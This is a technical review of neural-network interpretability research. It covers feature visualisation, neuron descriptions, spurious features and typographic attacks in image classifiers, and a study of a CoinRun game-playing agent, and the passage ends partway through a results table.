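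A simpler case shows why. Suppose an image consisted of only two numbers, the amount of dumbbell, x₁, and the amount of arm, x₂. Neuron A computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and neuron B computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dumbbell alone | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Arm alone | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Arm with dumbbell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

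Both neurons activate least for the empty image and most for an arm with a dumbbell. Their visualisations are identical, but A responds strongly to a bare dumbbell and B hardly responds to one. Someone who saw only the picture could not tell whether the network was likely to miss dumbbells on a rack, which is what one would want to know about the network behind the 2015 picture.

Even for neurons that are just weighted sums, the picture is not enough to predict activation. Geirhos and colleagues could guarantee accurate prediction only for a weighted sum of a single input number or for a neuron whose activation never changes. If users know that a neuron's activation changes very slowly from one image to the next, they can at least tell whether it is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

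The theorem is about guarantees, so it allows for the worst-case neuron that fits what the user knows. Real neurons may be more predictable, and participants who were right 82% of the time had clearly learned something from the pictures. The theorem also assumes that the user sees only the two extremes. In the example, measuring the activation for a bare dumbbell is enough to tell A from B. Dataset examples from the top of a neuron's range have the same weakness as an optimised image.

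### Better pictures

Most of these results concern one method from 2017, and later methods make better pictures. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of these, MACO. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and changes only the phases, which prevents the fine noise that spoils pictures of newer networks.

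Fel and colleagues tested MACO with 174 people, who had to choose between two copies of a photograph with different parts covered. The odds of a correct answer were about two to two and a half times as high with MACO's pictures as with no pictures. The older pictures did not help significantly. So the disappointing results of 2020 and 2021 do not apply equally to every method.

This experiment used only label outputs, for things such as peacocks, broccoli and hot dogs. Anyone who recognises broccoli in the picture knows to pick the copy that leaves the broccoli uncovered. An engineer with a mislabelled photograph already knows the name of the label, so the picture might help much less. People can also do well on such tasks by using common sense. In a pilot, where one of the two squares often landed on the background, people without any pictures were right 83% of the time. The researchers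 then moved that square to another object or another part of the same object.

More natural pictures can also make diagnosis harder, because, as Fel and colleagues point out, a picture may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious feature. In one test, they dropped the random cropping and noise that their recipe normally uses. The images looked less like photographs but raised the label's logit to 11.7, compared with about 5 for the full recipe.

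VITAL, the 2025 method that uses statistics of real images, goes further towards natural-looking pictures. It adjusts the picture until activations in earlier layers are distributed much as they are for photographs that strongly activate the neuron, rather than maximising an activation. It can also give less weight to activations that do not affect the neuron. A neuron for birds' beaks, for instance, is often active when the photograph contains grass, and without this weighting the picture might include grass.

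In a study with 58 participants, Görgün and colleagues found that people rated VITAL's pictures higher than those of earlier methods and described them more accurately in their own words. However, in one part of the study, participants judged how well a hidden neuron's picture matched photographs that activate it. VITAL builds its pictures from the statistics of such photographs, so a good match partly results from how the method works. VITAL also did best in a separate multiple-choice test.

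### Checking descriptions in words

Researchers have tested written descriptions of language-model neurons more directly than pictures. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and nothing else.

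By that strict standard, even these descriptions were often wrong. Only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted a description activated its neuron, and the descriptions covered half of the test cases that activated the neuron. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Within this group, higher-scoring descriptions were not more accurate.

The way GPT-4's descriptions were scored helps to explain this. Each score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a hundred does, the chance that at least one of the five will is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, so the wrong description will usually get an excellent score.

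Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced one neuron's activation with the value it had for a different input, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found little or no effect. The descriptions could still be right, because other neurons might carry the same information. But editing one of those neurons probably wouldn't correct the model's handling of years.

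GPT-2 XL was already an old model by then, and the methods have improved since, but scoring remains a problem. Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, brought 19 methods into one framework and found that many common scores fail simple sanity checks, including scores that use only strongly activating inputs or mix the strongest inputs with random ones. If every strongly activating photograph shows a dog, for example, "animal" fits them as well as "dog". Transluce chose its descriptions of Llama's neurons mostly using strongly activating excerpts, so they may share this weakness. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for describing polysemantic neurons, also scores descriptions by correlation, though on text held back for scoring.

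For image networks, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tests a neuron's label on generated images, which avoids the need to find suitable photographs. The researchers generate images of the labelled concept, measure the neuron's average activation on them, and rescale the result so that the candidate label with the weakest response scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. This test identifies a label whose images fail to activate the neuron, but it would not identify an incomplete label, since a neuron that responds to both cats and cars could score 1 for "cat".

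### From a picture to a test

Supporters of the pictures can fairly say they never claimed the pictures were enough. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues still consider the method useful for exploring networks, though not for confirming conclusions, and recommend always combining it with dataset examples and other methods.

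That seems right for image classifiers, although synthetic pictures largely failed in a game-playing agent. Looking at pictures takes little effort, so an investigator can discard nine bad guesses if the tenth survives a test. Most of the experiments above instead measured the average success of people who had to answer every time. Those people also did not have to find a fault, as participants in contests with planted faults have.

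A picture can suggest why a network makes a mistake, but it cannot confirm the explanation. VITAL's pictures of the three neurons that matter most to one network's "pineapple" label show collections of fruit. Many of the training photographs show pineapples among other fruit, so Görgün and colleagues take the pictures as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network has learned a peculiarity of its training data. Their suspicion is reasonable, and it suggests that the network will fail to recognise a pineapple on its own and may label a bowl of apples and bananas "pineapple".

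To find out, an investigator would collect photographs of both kinds, including some that activate the three neurons only moderately, and write down the expected labels before running the network. The investigator would then switch the neurons off and see whether the wrong labels change. If the network labels lone pineapples correctly from the start, the picture may still accurately show what the neurons respond to, but there is no such mistake for it to explain.

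## Predicting an image classifier's mistakes from what its neurons respond to

Several groups have used pictures or descriptions of what neurons respond to to predict what an image classifier will get wrong. Many of the predictions came true, most convincingly those about objects that often appear alongside the thing a label names. But the researchers usually tested them on photographs they had edited or specially selected, so the results are better evidence that a fault exists than of how often it causes errors in ordinary use.

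### Defects in the first layers

An early diagnosis of this kind led to the redesign of a network. In 2012, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky and his co-workers set a record on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied what the neurons in that network responded to. They kept one neuron's activation on a photograph, set every other activation in the layer to zero and worked backwards through the network to the pixels. This gave a rough image of what in the photograph had activated the neuron.

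Zeiler and Fergus found first-layer detectors for very fine and very coarse patterns, but few for anything in between. The second layer's pictures contained aliasing, the false patterns that appear when measurements are too far apart (a striped shirt can shimmer on television for the same reason). Each first-layer neuron covered a square of 11 by 11 pixels and moved across the image four pixels at a time. The researchers reduced the square to 7 by 7 and the step to two pixels, and the second-layer pictures became cleaner. In their copy of the original network, the right label was missing from the top five guesses for 18.1% of the 50,000 validation photographs. In the redesigned network this fell to 16.5%, or about 800 fewer failures.

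Some of the gain may have been unrelated to the visualisations. Krizhevsky had left out many connections in the third, fourth and fifth layers because he split the network between two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus restored them, and they don't report results for a version with only the first-layer changes. They also don't describe any kind of photograph that the old network got wrong and the new one got right, so they had found a general weakness in the design rather than the cause of a systematic mistake.

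Another of their experiments comes closer to diagnosing such mistakes. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct label more than covering the lettering did. Someone who looked only at the most active channel would have guessed wrongly about what the label depended on.

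### Mapping a whole layer

The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network had 96 channels, few enough to inspect one by one. Later layers have hundreds, which usually respond in combination. Carter and colleagues compare single neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal less about English than its common words do. Their activation atlases are maps of the common combinations in a layer. To make one for InceptionV1, they took these steps:

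1. They ran one million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network. For each photograph they picked one position at random, away from the edges, and recorded the activation of every neuron in the layer at that position. In a layer with 512 channels, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
2. They used UMAP, a program for simplifying data, to place the lists as points on a flat sheet, with similar lists close together.
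3. They drew a grid over the sheet and averaged the lists within each cell.
4. They made an optimised image for each average.
5. For every list, they estimated the attribution to each label (activation times the slope of the logit), and averaged these estimates within each cell too.

The fourth step needed a small change to the usual method. To visualise a combination v, one would normally maximise h · v, where h is the list of activations that the image produces. But the program can raise h · v by making the activations very large, even if their proportions are wrong. Carter and colleagues therefore maximised

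(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|h| |v|)ⁿ

which is h · v multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v. The cosine is 1 when the proportions match and gets smaller as they diverge.

The atlas of a middle layer has regions for animal heads, fur, feet, bare ground, water, lettering, people and fruit. Each cell shows the label it supports most. In early layers these labels are fairly arbitrary, because a texture alone is weak evidence for any label. The averages leave out context, so a cell that supports "great white shark" on average might not do so in every photograph.

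To compare two labels, Carter and colleagues kept only the activations with large attributions to them. They plotted the difference between the two attributions horizontally and used t-SNE, another layout program, to group similar activations vertically. An image at the far right supports one label much more than the other, while one in the middle supports both about equally. Keeping only the activations that support one of the two labels more than any other label would have hidden the most interesting cases, in which the network relies on something that mainly supports a third label.

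### Locomotives, baseballs and noodles

Carter and colleagues compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver". The snorkel side showed clear tubes and birdlike creatures. The scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic that strongly supported "steam locomotive". They suspected that the network used its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. When they pasted a picture of a steam locomotive into a photograph of a snorkeller, the label changed to "scuba diver".

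The best-known case came from comparing the labels "grey whale" and "great white shark". According to Carter's post for Google, the images for the shark label included the expected water and triangular fins, but also something like a baseball. The proposed explanation was that one detector responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

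Some invented logits show how size can matter in this way:

| Photograph | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ball | 12 | 10 | 2 | Grey whale |
| Small ball | 11 | 13 | 10 | Great white shark |
| Large ball | 10 | 16 | 18 | Baseball |

Each increase in the ball's size adds 3 to the shark logit and 8 to the baseball logit. But the shark logit starts higher because of the fin and the water, so a small ball is enough to make "great white shark" the top prediction.

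In the comparison of "frying pan" with "wok", noodles appeared on the wok side of the map, and they also strongly supported the label "carbonara". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the score for "frying pan", but by less than the other patches had lowered the scores for their original labels. Carter and colleagues had some reason to expect a smaller effect, because the noodle images lay closer to the middle of the map. They suspected that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

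### How often the patches worked

Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each comparison, including the one from the example, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of the original class. The label changed to the target in about 2 in 5 photographs. When they used the best of the four corners and the most effective size, it changed in about half. Part of that increase comes from having more attempts at each photograph.

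A pasted patch can change a label just by hiding something important, such as the handle of a frying pan. Carter and colleagues therefore compared each patch with a patch of random noise. This helps account for the effect of hiding part of the image, but it does not test whether the pasted object has to be a baseball. They had chosen similar labels to compare, so "great white shark" was probably already a strong candidate for many of the grey whales. Almost any conspicuous object, such as a tomato, might then have changed the label to "great white shark" for some of them.

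The researchers acknowledge other limits. They tested only one network, not every comparison suggested a patch, and some of the images in the maps had no effect when they tried them. The success rate of 2 in 5 therefore applies to patches that people had selected, not to odd-looking images in an atlas in general. The test photographs also came from the training set, which probably made the test harder because a network is usually most reliable on photographs it has trained on. The success rate on new photographs is unknown.

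Patches that a computer optimises to fool a network work far more reliably than the ones Carter and colleagues designed. Carter and colleagues thought a different approach from theirs would be better for finding such weaknesses systematically, and later researchers have automated the search for inputs that cause errors. They valued their patches because people had designed them from an understanding of the network, and because the atlas had revealed the weaknesses before anyone knew to look for them. The second reason is strong for the baseball patch, since nothing in a photograph of a shark suggests a baseball.

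However, few people will ever photograph a grey whale beside a baseball. Carter and colleagues used the atlas to predict how the network would respond to an edited picture, but they did not collect ordinary photographs that the network mislabelled for the same reason. The noodle finding is less surprising but probably more useful, because people cook noodles in frying pans.

### Written words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) examined CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Users can write their own labels for CLIP to choose from instead of relying on a fixed list. The researchers identified neurons that respond to the same subject in very different forms, including one that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Using optimised images and dataset examples,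 they found most of the neurons in one version of CLIP easy to interpret.

A neuron that responds to both a thing and its name should make the network vulnerable to misleading words. CLIP's neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$". According to OpenAI's announcement, researchers used such strings to make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank. Handwriting also worked. HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021) quotes the researchers on a Granny Smith apple that CLIP classified as an iPod after they stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. OpenAI called these typographic attacks, but its announcement doesn't report how often they succeeded.

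It is hard to tell how much of this prediction came from looking at neurons. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss ran the tests that confirmed them. Anyone who knew that CLIP could read might have thought of writing "iPod" on an apple without looking at any neurons. The piggy bank is better evidence for inspecting neurons, because the dollar signs do not spell the wrong label but work through an association that the neuron's responses had revealed.

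Other neurons suggested more serious mistakes. OpenAI reports one that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, and compares it to photo-tagging incidents in earlier systems. It also reports a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism. Both findings are good reasons to test the corresponding labels before anyone uses the network. But failing to find such a neuron would not be strong evidence that the network doesn't make the mistake. CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that the information was spread over many neurons.

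### Logical descriptions

A picture leaves the viewer to decide what it shows. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, had a program write the description as a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that labels scenes such as "corridor" and "swimming hole". The program had a set of photographs in which people had marked every object, part and colour, with 1,105 concepts in all. It compared the positions where a neuron was active with those where a formula applied:

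score = (positions where both hold) / (positions where at least one holds)

If a neuron is active at 100 positions and "water" applies at 300, with 60 positions in common, the score is 60 / (100 + 300 − 60), or about 0.18. The program started with single concepts, kept the ten best formulas at each stage and extended them with AND, OR and NOT.

The longer formulas corrected some misleading names. One neuron that had seemed to detect bullrings turned out to respond to sports fields in general, except football fields. With up to ten concepts per formula, the average score rose from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still low. If a neuron and its formula covered equal areas, a score of 0.099 would mean that only about 18% of each area overlapped the other. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31% to be polysemantic.

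Mu and Andreas then looked for neurons that supported a scene label for a dubious reason. One of the main contributors to "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue, so they made the water in a photograph blue. This changed the label to "grotto", both in the network they were studying and in several others trained on the same scenes, which suggests a bias in the training photographs. A neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label to "clean room", but only in the network they were studying, so this fault was probably specific to that network. The igloo worked fairly reliably at different sizes and positions, provided it was not too small. Another patch, which changed the label of a street to "fire escape", was less reliable.

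These are individual demonstrations, like the snorkel and the whale, but Mu and Andreas also looked for a general pattern. The better a formula fitted a neuron, the more accurate the network tended to be on photographs that activated the neuron (a correlation of 0.31, or about a tenth of the variation). The relation was reversed, with a correlation of −0.60, in a language network that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Its easily described neurons tended to respond to crude clues, such as the word "nobody". The network correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" followed from a description of three women preparing a meal. When Mu and Andreas changed the sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly reported a contradiction.

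A neuron that is easy to describe can be a good sign or a bad one, depending on whether what it detects is good evidence for the answer. Mu and Andreas caution against treating their formulas as causal proof, and note that a formula can only include concepts that someone has marked in the photographs. They also counted a neuron as active only at the 0.5% of positions where its activation was highest. For this reason, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended the method to several ranges of activation in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*.

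### Searching all of ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, examined the most important neurons for 232 ImageNet classes to find out how common such faults are, which a few well-chosen cases can't show. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small misleading changes to its input, because the neurons of such networks are easier to visualise. For each class, they ranked the neurons in the layer just before the logits by multiplying each neuron's average activation for the class by its weight to that class's logit. They took the top five per class, 1,160 in all.

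Crowd workers saw the five photographs that activated each neuron most, heat maps of the important regions, and versions of the photographs altered to activate the neuron more strongly. For each neuron, five workers judged whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi counted the neuron as spurious if most of the five chose a separate object or the background. They counted 160 neurons (14%) as spurious, and 93 of the classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. The true number may be higher, because spurious neurons were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked at the top.

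These counts could be misleading if five photographs were too few to reveal what a neuron responds to. For each spurious neuron, Singla and Feizi therefore took the class's 65 most activating photographs and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers thought the highlighted feature was the same in both sets.

To measure how much ordinary networks depended on these features, Singla and Feizi added mild noise to the relevant region of each photograph. They chose noise over black squares because black squares are unlike anything in the training photographs. The clearest case was "drake", the male duck, which a standard ResNet-50 labelled correctly in 95.4% of photographs. Noise on a spurious feature, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 points for noise on a part of the bird, such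 as its head. Across the classes as a whole, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious features as from noise on the objects themselves.

This is good evidence that the networks use the surroundings, and it suggests that they will miss some ducks on dry land, but it does not show that they will label an empty pond "drake". Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for this more troubling kind of error in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They called a feature harmful only if it could produce the label when the object was absent.

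They also used a network trained to withstand misleading changes, but examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones. For each class, they multiplied every activation in the layer before the logits by its weight to the class. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations that varied most among the training photographs. This splits the class's logit into a sum:

logit = α₁ + α₂ + … + constant

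Each α is the contribution of one combination. One of the main combinations for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%. In the robust network that Singla and Feizi's approach uses, the five most important single neurons for "hummingbird" all picked out similar photographs, and none picked out the feeder.

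Neuhaus and colleagues made an optimised image for each of 128 combinations per class, starting from plain grey, and kept the ten images that the network assigned to the class with the highest probability. A researcher then checked these images alongside training photographs and heat maps, which took about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 harmful features remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes. The optimised images were useful mainly for judging how harmful a feature was. If an image optimised from grey shows a feeder without a bird, and the network confidently labels it "hummingbird", the bird is evidently not necessary for that label.

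The researchers confirmed this with real photographs. They searched a collection of nine million for pictures that contained a feature but not the object, and four networks all mislabelled many of them. The networks labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They also labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an available label. These examples are more convincing than the pasted baseball, because nobody had edited the photographs and the researchers had used only one of the four networks to find the features.

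Neuhaus and colleagues then collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features and compared them with test photographs of the class. For the hummingbird feeder feature, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a randomly chosen photograph of a feeder without a bird. A network's score is the average of this chance over all the features. A perfect network would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

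Neuhaus and colleagues also tried a repair called SpuFix, which subtracts the contribution of a spurious combination of neurons from the logit whenever that contribution is positive. Suppose a photograph of an empty feeder has a "hummingbird" logit of 14, of which the feeder contributes 5, and the next label has 11. After the subtraction, "hummingbird" falls to 9 and is no longer the top label. With a real hummingbird at the feeder, the logit might fall from 20 to 15 and still be the highest. To repair another network, they first find the combination of its neurons that varies most closely with the original one over the training photographs.

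| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| EVA-G/14 | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The repair helped the robust ResNet-50 much more than the three ordinary networks in the table. A second robust ResNet-50, from earlier research, gained nearly as much, rising from 0.651 to 0.764. Neuhaus and colleagues had used the robust ResNet-50 in the table both to find the features and to choose the test photographs, which probably makes it look worse relative to the others. They kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had mislabelled, so the scores do not measure how often a network would mislabel a randomly chosen photograph of a bird feeder. Still, the modest improvement in the ordinary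 networks, which came with almost no loss of accuracy, suggests that the same features contributed to their errors.

### Newer vision models

Most recent image networks are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use components called attention heads to pass information between them. These networks make the same kinds of mistake. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports the association between graffiti and freight cars that Neuhaus and colleagues had found three years before. The researchers started from a photograph containing graffiti, traced which learned features produced the label and identified one for graffiti. Switching it off made the network less dependent on graffiti, with little loss of overall accuracy. But the researchers had chosen a photograph with a suspicious object in it, so their task was easier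 than discovering an association that nobody suspects.

Neuhaus and colleagues blamed such associations mainly on the training photographs, because different networks had learned the same ones. Kang and Anzaku (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, found that the training method also matters a lot, even for networks with the same design. They remove one patch of the image at a time and measure the effect on the output, without inspecting any neurons. One of their examples is classifying breast masses in medical images, where a network that relies on the wrong part of the image could harm patients.

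*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also tried to reduce CLIP's mistakes with written words. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features. The researchers compared ordinary photographs with copies that had misleading words added, and suppressed the features associated with the words. CLIP's score rose from 0.54 to 0.79 on one set of test images, but only from 0.66 to 0.72 and from 0.63 to 0.67 on two others. An existing defence did about as well. Using both raised the first score to 0.88, so the learned features had probably captured only part of the problem.

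*Dyslexify* (2025) locates the problem in CLIP's attention heads. Information about written words appears abruptly in the second half of the model's layers, where the heads add it and the layers of ordinary neurons seem to remove or obscure it. The proposed repair is therefore to switch off a group of heads. If this account is right, someone who inspected only neurons could find many that respond to words and still miss the heads that add the information.

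*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026) still treats typographic attacks as an open problem. In its example, a network classifies a cat as a goose because someone has written "Goose" on the picture. The paper looks for the smallest set of components that can be altered to protect the network from misleading words without making it worse at labelling ordinary photographs.

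## A game-playing agent's failures examined

An image classifier gives one answer per photograph, but a game-playing network acts hundreds of times, and a bad move may cause a failure several steps later. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) examines a network that plays a simple video game called CoinRun. The researchers explained several of its failures, then edited the network to confirm that it used the detectors they had found. The following year, other researchers found a much larger fault that the visualisations had not revealed: the agent ran past the coin whenever it was moved from its usual place.

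### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out the original rules of CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Hitting an obstacle in between kills the character. The coin is the only reward, and a level ends when the character dies, reaches the coin or has taken 1,000 steps. A program generates each layout at random, so an agent that trains on enough different levels cannot rely on memorising routes.

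Hilton and colleagues trained their agent, a game-playing network, by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training adjusts its weights to make the rewarded ones more likely. The agent receives a single frame of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and has no memory. Two shaded squares in the corner of the frame show how fast the character is moving.

The network has five convolutional layers, like those of an image classifier, and ten outputs. Nine are logits for the possible actions. The program turns them into probabilities (the policy) and draws each move at random from them. The tenth output, the value function, estimates the chance of reaching the coin, with a small discount for every step it will take:

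value = average of 0.999ᵗ

Here t is the number of steps until the agent collects the coin, and a lost level counts as 0. A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 51 steps gives a value of 95%, and one 20 steps away gives 98%. Training uses the value function to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, but the agent doesn't use it to choose moves. After about 2 billion steps of training, the agent failed about 1 level in 200.

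### Clouds of colour

Optimised images had worked well for InceptionV1 but worked poorly for the game-playing agent. In the first layer they looked much like those of an image classifier, but in later layers they were featureless clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues tried more and less jitter, penalising extreme colours, and maximising several other quantities. They also retrained the network with randomly generated artwork and with noise added to the frames. None of these changes noticeably improved the images.

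"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that CoinRun may not require much visual ability. The same few drawings appear in every level, so a network can recognise a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels without learning what buzzsaws look like in general. Such shortcuts work on frames from the game but behave unpredictably on the vast number of other possible images, and feature visualisation searches among those images when it optimises an input to activate a neuron.

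Real frames from the agent's play worked much better. The researchers took a few thousand, used matrix factorisation to group the channels of the third convolutional layer, and cut out the patches that activated each group most. Some groups clearly responded to coins, others to buzzsaws, boxes, the ends of platforms or long walls. Most groups consisted almost entirely of one channel, so single neurons in this network were already fairly easy to interpret.

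A few labels remained doubtful. The researchers labelled one group "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" because it often responded to platforms without buzzsaws, although every one of its top patches contained a buzzsaw. The coin group also responded to the speed indicator when the character was running right at full speed. The researchers discovered this by finding the frame that drew the strongest response at each screen position separately, since the indicator is always in the same corner and coins never appear there.

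For the interface, the researchers grouped value-function attributions instead of activations, which picked out more of the objects that mattered. They calculated these attributions with integrated gradients, starting from zero activation, and gave each group a colour. The interface replays a game with these colours over the frame, showing which objects raise the value function's estimate and which lower it. In one frame, ten combinations of position and group accounted for over 80% of the total attribution, so a viewer has only a few things to look at.

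### Explaining lost levels

Hilton and colleagues used the interface to go through a few lost levels step by step, and could usually work out what had gone wrong. They published three examples, which they describe as hand-picked:

- While the character was in the air, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The agent steered too far right, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared it was too late to avoid it.
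- The agent pressed "down" to delay a jump. The same button makes the character step off a box, and it landed on an enemy.
- The character was about to land on a platform when the platform moved below the edge of the screen. The agent did not steer far enough to the right to reach it.

The first and third cases follow from the agent's lack of memory, since it sees only the current frame and cannot allow for something it saw a moment earlier. This is a good explanation, and it predicts that the agent will have trouble whenever something dangerous is briefly out of sight. However, someone who knew the network had no memory could probably have found the same explanation by watching a recording. The interface also makes it possible to check whether the buzzsaw detectors contributed to the estimate at each moment. A stronger test would be to replay the jump many times, with the buzzsaw hidden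 in half the replays. Repetition matters because the agent's moves are partly random, and Hilton and colleagues note that an unlucky draw often contributed to a failure.

"Understanding RL Vision" also examines moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. At one, the function's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The network's coin detectors had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall. If the agent were certain to succeed, a jump of this size would mean that the coin was suddenly about 30 steps closer.

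At another moment the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, again for one step. The character, drawn in grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw detectors. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the attribution to the character was larger. This explanation is less certain than the one for the coin, because most groups in the buzzsaw frame had both large positive and large negative attributions, and part of the total lay outside all the groups. Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for that.

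Both false detections were errors in a running estimate, too brief to affect what the agent did. The researchers found them by searching for surprising moments. The pictures then helped to explain them, which is a more modest achievement than revealing an unnoticed mistake.

### Blinding the agent

To test their labels, the researchers edited the weights so that the network could no longer use a chosen group. If v is the list of numbers that describes the group and a is the list of activations at some position, the edited network works with

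a′ = a − (a · v / |v|²) v

This edit removes the part of a that points along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Because each group consisted almost entirely of one channel, the edit was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel from the next layer. The researchers made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels lost to each cause.

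| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited for buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited for left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit raised deaths by buzzsaw from 37 to 1,276, while deaths from other causes stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that the group detects buzzsaws and that the agent uses it to avoid them. The second edit also raised deaths from enemies moving right, from 12 to 97, probably because enemies can turn round after the agent should have reacted but before the collision.

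In the last row, where the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, far more than the edited agent lost to visible ones. By this measure, the first edit removed about 39% of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure raised this to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which an investigator who relied on the one clear picture would have missed.

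Both edits made the agent worse. An edit can show that a detector helps the agent avoid buzzsaws without repairing a failure to avoid one, and Hilton and colleagues list as an open question whether such editing can improve a network. They report no edit that would have prevented any of the three losses. Two of the losses involved objects out of sight, and the obvious repair for those would be to give the network a memory.

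### Variety and interpretability

The third layer was the only one with many interpretable groups. Groups in earlier layers seemed to have memorised combinations of colours, and those in later layers mixed several objects in ways that were hard to decipher. Hilton and colleagues noticed a parallel in the game, which randomises only the arrangement of objects. The artwork and the basic plan of dodging things on the way to a coin stay the same from level to level.

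This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network will usually develop interpretable features for an aspect of its task, such as colours or objects, if and only if that aspect varies enough during training. The "only if" makes sense because a network that sees little variety can do just as well by memorising particular cases. They meant the "if" more loosely, since the network also needs some use for the feature.

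To test it, they trained networks on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then separately rated eight features per network. They looked for features that consistently picked out the same objects and whose attributions made sense. These are the averages of the published results:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
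|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
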